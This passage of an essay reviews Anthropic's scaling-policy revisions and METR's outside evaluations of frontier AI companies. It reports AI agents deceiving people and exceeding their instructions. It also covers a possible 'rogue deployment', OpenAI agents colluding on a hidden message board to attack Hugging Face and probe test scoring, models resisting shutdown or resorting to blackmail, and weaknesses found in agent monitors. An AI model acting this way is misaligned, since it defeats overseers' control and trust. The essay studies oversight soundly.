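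He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running five kilometres, where people run faster if they aim for a personal record than if they aim for the world record. Anthropic had based its upper levels on what would make the risk low, without asking whether it could do those things. This is awkward for anyone helping a company design a policy, because the measures that would make the risk low may be the ones that no company will adopt alone.

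Another remedy would have been to let outsiders, rather than the people under pressure, decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky favours outside review, but he was reluctant to commit to it early because a reviewer can criticise a company using confidential information, and the company can't easily answer in public. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them.

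### How the escape clause widened

Anthropic's first policy also had an escape clause, but it was narrower than the one METR had suggested. Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. Later versions of the policy moved away from that position.

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead with weaker safeguards | What it would have to do |
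|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent | Consult governments and, as far as possible, publish its reasons |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | If a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |
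| 3.0 (February 2026) | No special condition, since the stronger safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry | Explain its reasoning in a published report |

The first two versions both allowed an exception to the promise to pause, but the condition in the second was much more likely to occur. Few people expect a rogue state to be on the verge of causing a catastrophe with AI, whereas rivals with weaker safeguards are common in a competitive market. From October 2024, then, the promise depended on what competitors did. Most people seem not to have noticed, and some readers saw little difference between the two versions because both allowed an exception.

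Anthropic also loosened smaller promises. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released its first model with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had described the abilities that would require more than ASL-3, but it had not developed the warning-sign tests it originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. About a week before the May release, Anthropic also amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders.

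In its log, Anthropic reported some minor lapses during its first year under the policy. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. Each of these changes has a sensible explanation, and nearly all of them made the policy easier to comply with.

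### Version 3

The new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Protecting weights from theft by states has moved to the list of recommendations, along with making a "strong argument" that a very capable model won't cause a catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals had weaker ones, but now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

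Two kinds of documents partly replace the commitment to pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment and safeguards, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and give the company's reasons for going ahead. They also cover models that only employees can use, if those models add significantly to the risk. If Anthropic's reasons include what rivals are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the report.

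Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: the ambiguous tests made a weak case for action by others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the design. He says the poor prospects for regulation were already known by then, though he grants that the situation might be different if political will to slow AI down were strong.

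He also thinks that a pause by Anthropic alone would backfire in current conditions. Other companies would use the opportunity to raise more money and hire more easily, while Anthropic would look alarmist. He adds that the leader in a race is the most believable party to propose a draw. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in the future, and has written a private document on when one would make sense. But he rejects committing to one in advance, since he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions.

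Karnofsky's critics reasonably answer that a company deciding in the moment will be under the commercial pressure that the commitment was supposed to resist. He grants that the flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing, and that these policies depend on having employees who take them seriously.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund wrote the most balanced outside analysis. Their first reaction was rather negative, and they worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, going ahead without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, and a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic believed its own warnings. A report in which the company admits high risk while defending a release won't cause the same alarm. They worried less about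 this than others did, because they had never thought a pause likely and the escape clause had already made the commitment conditional.

They raise several other concerns:

- Rivals that had copied Anthropic's framework might weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.
- If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it does.
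- The company could have made more cheap promises without conditions, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it releases a very capable model.
- Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports.

They saw Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment more favorably when they compared it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed it would then lose its ability to do safety research. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, whether or not that was true. Dropping the commitment openly and publishing more information seemed better to them than either.

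They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They liked a new promise to match a competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable, because it could help good practices spread.

The comparison leaves out a fourth possibility, in which Anthropic kept the old commitment and added the new reports. Karnofsky considered and rejected this. He argues that it would have given staff two incompatible plans to work from and created pressure for every Risk Report to conclude that no threshold had been crossed.

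### The dispute over broken promises

Critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic and its supporters had described the old one. In the 2023 text, Anthropic said that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, and Hubinger replied that the person evidently hadn't read the policy and called such criticism lazy. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it would keep Anthropic from giving in to a later temptation to break its commitments.

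Some of them also told Habryka that Anthropic would achieve security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it failed. He thought that level of security was plainly unachievable and said so at the time. Others replied that he should defer to the company's security experts.

Hubinger says in his defence that he was answering a question about whether the text was clear, that it was clear, and that he never claimed Anthropic would not change it. Habryka compares this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them.

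Ruben Bloom, another critic, sees a pattern in Anthropic employees' reassurances. In 2022 they told him the company would not push forward the frontier of AI abilities, and when that stopped being true, they pointed to the RSP. Mowshowitz also had the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and argues that the company must have known people were basing career decisions on that impression.

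Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if others did not, and that the company is responsible for that impression. But he says the policy always allowed revisions, including removing key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He never expected a completely new kind of document to change only in its details. He has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it, and has asked critics for them.

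Hubinger's exchange meets the first half of that request, because it is in writing and its author was a senior employee. The second half is harder to meet. Habryka believes the policy made it socially acceptable for Anthropic's staff to work there and got critics to leave them alone. If so, this is the clearest example of engagement giving a company legitimacy, since Anthropic benefited for more than two years from promising a sacrifice it never made. But nobody has counted the people who took a job, invested money or held back criticism because of the policy.

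Many of the critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the commitment. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people who break promises should still answer for it. Mowshowitz is glad the company announced the change before it had to. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, accepts that the company misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026.

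### Was the effort on conditional commitments wasted?

Habryka's larger complaint is that the AI safety community put most of its people and money into conditional commitments. In his account, it could have campaigned for direct limits in 2023 instead. The plan was for METR and Apollo Research to develop the tests that would trigger each commitment, while people inside companies and governments negotiated what it would require. He estimates that plans of this kind absorbed around 60 per cent of talent and funding. He now considers them dead, because the tests produced no clear results and no company kept a promise that required a major sacrifice.

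Karnofsky disputes both this history and the lesson drawn from it. He says that testing models for dangerous abilities was popular before anyone proposed RSPs and is useful without them, and that most people in AI safety work on neither. Political support for slowing AI has fallen well short of what he hoped, but he thinks this counts against campaigns for an immediate pause even more than against RSPs, because in his view those campaigns have made no progress. Testing for danger and adding safeguards to match has changed what companies do, and legislators have drawn on the approach. He also thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because it would have come before researchers could learn much from more capable models.

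Habryka replied that he had never proposed a sudden pause in 2023. He meant measures that would slow companies down gradually, such as making them liable for harm, taxing chips or halting the construction of data centres. Legislators had seriously considered some of these without needing any test of a model's abilities. He thinks that policymakers who understand the danger find their own reasons to act, and that too few people had been explaining it to them.

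The 60 per cent estimate is a guess, and parts of it fell when questioned. Habryka first said that most of Anthropic's safety work revolved around the RSP, then lowered his figure to 15 to 20 per cent of the company's work. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that only two or three of its current employees had left full-time jobs in technical safety research to join. Another participant named more than a dozen employees with earlier ties to the field and argued that they would otherwise be working on something related. Habryka added that generalists and good communicators are scarcer than technical researchers, so the loss to campaigning could be large even if the loss to research was small.

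Karnofsky's comparison also doesn't adjust for the effort put into each approach. If most of the effort went into conditional commitments, it is no surprise that they achieved more than campaigns with fewer people. Judging which approach is better requires knowing what each achieved for the resources it used, and neither side has those figures.

Karnofsky notes that hopes for strong regulation were near their peak when RSPs appeared in 2023, a few months after leading scientists had first warned publicly of catastrophe. Offering a voluntary alternative to a law that year was risky if those hopes were realistic, but less so if they were an illusion, as Karnofsky now thinks they were.

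### Later versions and rivals' responses

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April 2026, it stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which partly addresses the concern about self-reporting. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

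By early April, Anthropic had completed two of the Roadmap's goals, launching ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Meeting them within weeks suggests that they were not very demanding. A harder goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company did this with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early, after expressing only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but this is at least an example of an ambitious target that was achievable.

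The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic's main rivals have also loosened their promises to pause. Williams and Freund had feared that Anthropic's revision would give others an excuse to do so, though the same competitive pressure could have led each company to loosen its promises independently.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still believes that good practices spread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He names no practice or company, so nobody can check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but notes that candidates may praise a practice because it helps them get the job. He also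 objects that Anthropic's lead speeds up the race for everyone, and that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes.

### A threshold and a delay

The first real test of the new policy came in November 2026. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, and that it had said the day before that its newest released model probably had not met the threshold. METR had just found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

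Anthropic's old policy defined one of its upper thresholds in much the same way. According to Karnofsky, declaring that threshold crossed would have required the company to pause or slow down. Under version 3, the declaration requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its Roadmap. Anthropic did make the declaration, which lends some support to his view that people judge risk more honestly when the answer doesn't trigger a drastic penalty.

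Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and make its model weights harder to steal. The company was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and the policy did not require it.

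Supporters of the revision can point out that Anthropic paused when its leaders thought it wise, even without a binding commitment. But the delay is short, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try out a wait of only 14 days.

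It is also unclear how much the delay costs Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. If short delays do this little harm to the company, Anthropic could have promised some in advance without risking its position.

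Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. A six-week delay accompanied by a rising share price hardly meets that standard. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

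## What outside evaluators gained from working with companies

Anthropic decides for itself when a model has crossed one of its thresholds, and its rivals do much the same. An outside evaluator can check such a decision, but usually only with models and documents the company chooses to share. METR has the fullest public record of this work because it publishes the terms of its access along with its results.

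### The bargain

A company can offer an evaluator things its customers never see, such as an unreleased model, a version with the safety filters turned off, or internal test results. In return, the evaluator accepts limits on its time, what it can examine, what it must keep secret and what it can publish. The company gets a second opinion that may catch its mistakes. If the opinion is favourable, the company can also show it to customers and governments.

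*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access gives a full view and lets evaluators retrain the model. Information includes the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. The time evaluators have had before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

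When evaluators are short of any of these, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. A clean result from a rushed test is therefore weak evidence of safety, although a company can advertise it just as easily as one from a thorough test.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about outside evaluators, who could leak trade secrets or unintentionally carry know-how from one client to another. Supervising them also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, could probably deal with most of these problems.

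METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for its information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames to discuss it. METR's *Updates* page reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

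### METR's rules and aims

METR runs on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, though it previously allowed them if the employees were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its money. METR is not short of money at the moment, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Google, by contrast, paid the outside groups that tested its Gemini 1.5 Pro model in 2024.

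METR accepts free use of companies' models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Under these rules, companies can't threaten METR's budget, but they can still decline to invite it back.

METR says its mission is to publish evidence about what advanced AI can do, what the risks are and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". According to an informal account from inside the organisation, METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current systems are, and to be boring and neutral about it. The plan is that if politicians later become much more willing to act, METR could help them act sensibly. In the meantime, it can find problems that companies have missed and make companies more likely to share serious incidents and analyse them properly.

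METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told 80,000 Hours that nothing METR had done by then amounted to "meaningful oversight". Confidentiality agreements covered the work, and METR had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something worrying. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* corrected the belief that METR was an auditor and said that whether it became one would depend partly on companies' willingness to give it access.

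### How access grew

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. Public information in 2024 suggested that it had received no special access since. Many people in AI safety assumed it had, so METR's name may have reassured them about models it had not tested before release.

Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. Someone involved later gave a more ordinary explanation, that Anthropic was rebuilding the system that ran its models and both organisations kept changing the people responsible. The same person proposed that whenever ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too.

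| Period | METR's work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Models before release | Confidentiality agreements, with no formal right to raise an alarm |
| Summer 2025 | Evaluation of GPT-5 | The model's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Companies had to approve certain reports in this period |
| February–March 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | The best internal models of four companies, with unedited reasoning | No company approval, but a right to redact and to leave silently |
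| July–August 2026 | Hugging Face investigation | Six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 agent transcripts | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| August–October 2026 | Assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress | Eleven weeks at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |

A low test score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that reading GPT-5's reasoning during its evaluation helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, though METR had to take the answers largely on trust.

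Improvement was uneven. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, according to Charnock and colleagues.

### The models that companies keep to themselves

Testing a model just before release misses the period when only the company is using it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers that period. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own).

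METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the deeper access let METR put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Some of the evidence came from incidents that companies reported privately to METR. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when faced with hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent doing anything egregious to gain long-term power.

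During the same period, outside evaluators also helped companies in a more practical way. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems it uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI. A company can use these findings even if it never publishes them.

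The four companies saw a draft of the Frontier Risk Report a week before publication, as a courtesy. They had no right to approve it, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier deals. But METR also says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have left without METR telling the public, as long as it left before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

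METR adds that its need for good relationships influenced its choices. It objected to relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

The missing comparisons are a loss because being safer than its rivals helps a company's reputation only if outsiders can tell which companies are safer. METR was better placed to judge that than anyone who grades companies from their published documents.

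### The Hugging Face investigation

METR also aims to have serious incidents properly analysed, and it had a chance to pursue this after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 28 July, METR published the questions it thought outside investigators should answer after such an incident. The next day, it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resembled questions on METR's list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

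The agreement left out other questions from METR's list, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

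Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher did the work at OpenAI's offices, where they had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. METR significantly expanded and revised its account as a result. Those changes came from cooperation, since OpenAI was under no obligation to METR and could have let the first version stand.

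METR listed what it could not rule out:

- Agents might have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board, though METR thought this unlikely.
- Agents that wanted to alter the records of their own actions might have succeeded at some point without METR noticing.
- The AI that METR used to analyse the transcripts might have lied or deliberately misled it.

The last possibility arose because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. METR used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, do most of the analysis. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR worried that this had made its view of them too charitable. METR also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

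OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the published text notes it. METR also says it was consciously worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting.

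OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's document in advance, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

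Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported one of the most important findings, OpenAI's conclusion that training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. The investigators had no mandate to look at training, so they could neither confirm that conclusion nor say whether the problem was worse than OpenAI described.

### Reviews of Anthropic

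METR has also reviewed the arguments in Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR then published an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

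Anthropic's next report, in August, received two reviews. METR published the first in October, and it covered misalignment, in which models pursue goals their makers don't want.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but doubted the company's view that those models had not crossed its early-warning threshold.

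According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted more than eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

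METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

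Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of what makes research faster would help rivals. But without that account, the public can't check an estimate that ranges from modest to dramatic acceleration.

The access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was probably too high, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

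This is some of the best evidence in METR's record that working with a company achieved something that would not have happened otherwise. An outsider needed access to the private version to compare the two, and an evaluator that Anthropic had fully co-opted would have had little reason to publish the difference.

Access has since become more formal. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

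Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The November assessment described a broader right to redact anything non-public. Work on that assessment began in August, so older terms may have applied, and METR's next assessment should show whether the narrower categories make a difference.

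### Do evaluations depend on laws that don't exist?

Gabriel Alfour, who advises ControlAI, thinks outside evaluation is harmful. In 2026 he criticized a plan published by Apollo Research, which assumes that regulations will demand independent audits and require action when the results are worrying. Alfour says no such regulations exist. Until they do, he argues, a company can release a model even after an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in it, while evaluators take up people and money that could have gone into campaigning for the missing laws.

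Several readers replied that laws do exist, naming the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and statutes in Texas and South Korea. One added that the European code of practice already calls for external evaluation of the most serious risks. Others said that legislators find it hard to require a test nobody knows how to run, but if evaluators are already doing the work, a law only has to make it compulsory.

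METR's policy work gives this reply some support. It has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing whether people could lose control of AI. It commented on several US government proposals between 2023 and 2025, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. None of this shows that METR led governments to write a rule they would not have written otherwise.

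Alfour is therefore wrong that no regulation applies to evaluations, but his point about consequences still holds. A law can require a company to test a model and publish the result without requiring it to act on a bad result.

Alfour's complaint about lost effort is harder to judge. He recommends ControlAI as an alternative use of the money, so he has an interest in the answer. But at least one reader who thought he had overstated his case agreed that the funds could have done more elsewhere. That reader preferred Palisade Research, which reported that some AI models resisted being shut down. Alfour says that instead of evaluators' results, ControlAI now mostly uses Palisade's report and Anthropic's finding that models may resort to blackmail, so one of the campaign's two main examples came from safety research inside a company.

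### Who has to prove what

Alfour's second argument is that companies should have to prove beyond doubt that their research is safe before they continue, because leading experts have warned of human extinction and disagree about how to prevent it. Evaluators start from the opposite position, that companies may continue until somebody demonstrates a danger. Alfour notes that evaluators admit they can't show that a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute says its aim is not to designate any system as "safe".

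One reader answered that this burden comes from the law. In countries such as Britain and the United States, a new product is usually legal until somebody persuades legislators to restrict it. American drug companies did not have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, after a public disaster and decades of weaker rules. On this view, evaluators are helping to build the early stages of a similar system for AI.

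Anthropic has to argue in its Risk Reports that the danger is low, and METR has recently been reviewing whether those arguments hold up. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Alfour wants. But in May METR found that Anthropic hadn't met that burden, and nothing required Anthropic to stop.

Another reader worried that telling a politician that today's models can't yet cause some disaster, even if true, could make the politician complacent about next year's models. METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust could have that effect, despite its warning that this would change within months. METR's November estimate seems to have had the opposite effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) says that the estimate led many people to expect dangerous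 systems sooner.

Alfour also says that evaluators avoid the subject of extinction, and that people take their silence as a sign that the situation isn't urgent. He found the word "extinction" nowhere on the UK institute's website, twice on METR's and once on Apollo's. METR does warn, in describing its mission, that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that this could cause "enormous harm". Readers are unlikely to conclude from this that METR considers the risk small, though its language is much milder than ControlAI's.

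### Dependence on companies

The third argument is that evaluators are not independent. Companies decide whether evaluators get access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Alfour says insiders have told him they would lose access if they publicly opposed the companies.

Alfour also points to careers and friendships. METR's chief executive worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, argued in 2019 that companies should lead on AI governance and later led OpenAI's governance team. Alfour thinks people in this position will share the companies' blind spots and hesitate to criticise possible future employers.

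Readers accepted the point about access more readily than the one about careers. Few people understand these systems well enough to test them, and many of those people have worked at the companies that build them. Financial regulators hire from Wall Street for the same reason. One reader called it unfair to infer bad conduct from someone's former employer or housemate, and wanted critics to point to specific decisions instead. Alfour replied that companies keep so much secret that outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

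METR itself has since given direct evidence, admitting that its relationships affected what it wrote about all four companies in the spring and about OpenAI in August. Alfour's anonymous sources are hard to assess, but METR made its statements on the record, and few organisations would volunteer them.

Working with companies seems to affect the tone, detail and scope of evaluators' reports more than their conclusions. METR said publicly that Anthropic had failed to support one claim about risk and might have missed its own warning threshold, and Anthropic gave METR access again after the first of those criticisms. This suggests that public criticism does not always end access, but it is weaker evidence about harsher criticism, such as a call to stop building a model, which METR has not tried.

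Anthropic says it wants evaluators who own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions but cannot do the work without Anthropic's data, computers and staff. A company that values a reputation for safety less might react differently to bad news, and METR has published nothing comparable about xAI or DeepSeek.

### Whether a finding changed a release

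Alfour believes no company has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before release because of an outside evaluation. METR's list of its work since 2023 contains no counterexample. The list includes evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, and mentions no delay to either.

The list does contain smaller effects. METR recommended changes to the safety experiments for OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2025 and published details of how OpenAI followed up. METR's review in May led it to expect a revised Risk Report from Anthropic. These changes improved tests and explanations, but the companies still released the models.

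The best candidates for a larger gain are Anthropic's threshold declaration and its training delay in November 2026, both of which came within a month of METR's review. But Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, before METR finished its work, and Anthropic's staff had also seen the data that worried METR. Unless the staff explain how the two decisions were made, outsiders can't tell whether METR changed them, sped them up or merely agreed with them.

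The lack of delayed releases may also have an innocent explanation, since even in November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it had reviewed was low. It would count more heavily against evaluators if one had called a model too dangerous to release and the company had released it anyway. The timing of access also matters, because an evaluator who starts less than a week before a planned release has little chance of changing anything except the documents that accompany it.

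### Government institutes

Even the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't need donations and helps to fund METR, has depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. The British government and the press reported that companies had promised to let it test models before release, but the record of the relevant session at the UK's 2023 AI safety summit contains no specific commitment to do so. In early 2024, the only recent example of such access on the public record was some minimal sharing by Google DeepMind.

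By 2025 companies were giving the institute access more regularly, but its official status did not get it more time. It had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Apollo. It also recruits from the same companies as the nonprofits do, and Google DeepMind describes its work with the institute as part of a broader collaboration with the British government. A ministry that wants investment from AI companies may have reasons to keep them happy that a charity doesn't have.

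The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code doesn't define "appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information could qualify for a low-risk model. A company could meet that standard while telling an evaluator far less than Anthropic told METR.

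Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The working conditions are similar, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can send the evaluators away. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge is still only a promise, and it lets the companies choose whom they work with.

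Officials with legal powers can ask questions that evaluators working at a company's invitation cannot. In the week that METR published its findings on the Hugging Face incident, Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over it. A subpoena's scope does not require OpenAI's agreement, so it could cover the training and safeguards that METR had to leave out. A state prosecutor's office would probably still need people like METR's staff to interpret a thousand agent transcripts.

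## Influence from inside: grants, board seats, membership and staff

Evaluators see what a company shows them, usually after the model has been built. Directors and employees take part in decisions much earlier, and many people have chosen careers, and funders have made some large grants, in the hope of changing those decisions. The evidence about their influence comes mostly from single cases, usually described by people who had a stake in the outcome.

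### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

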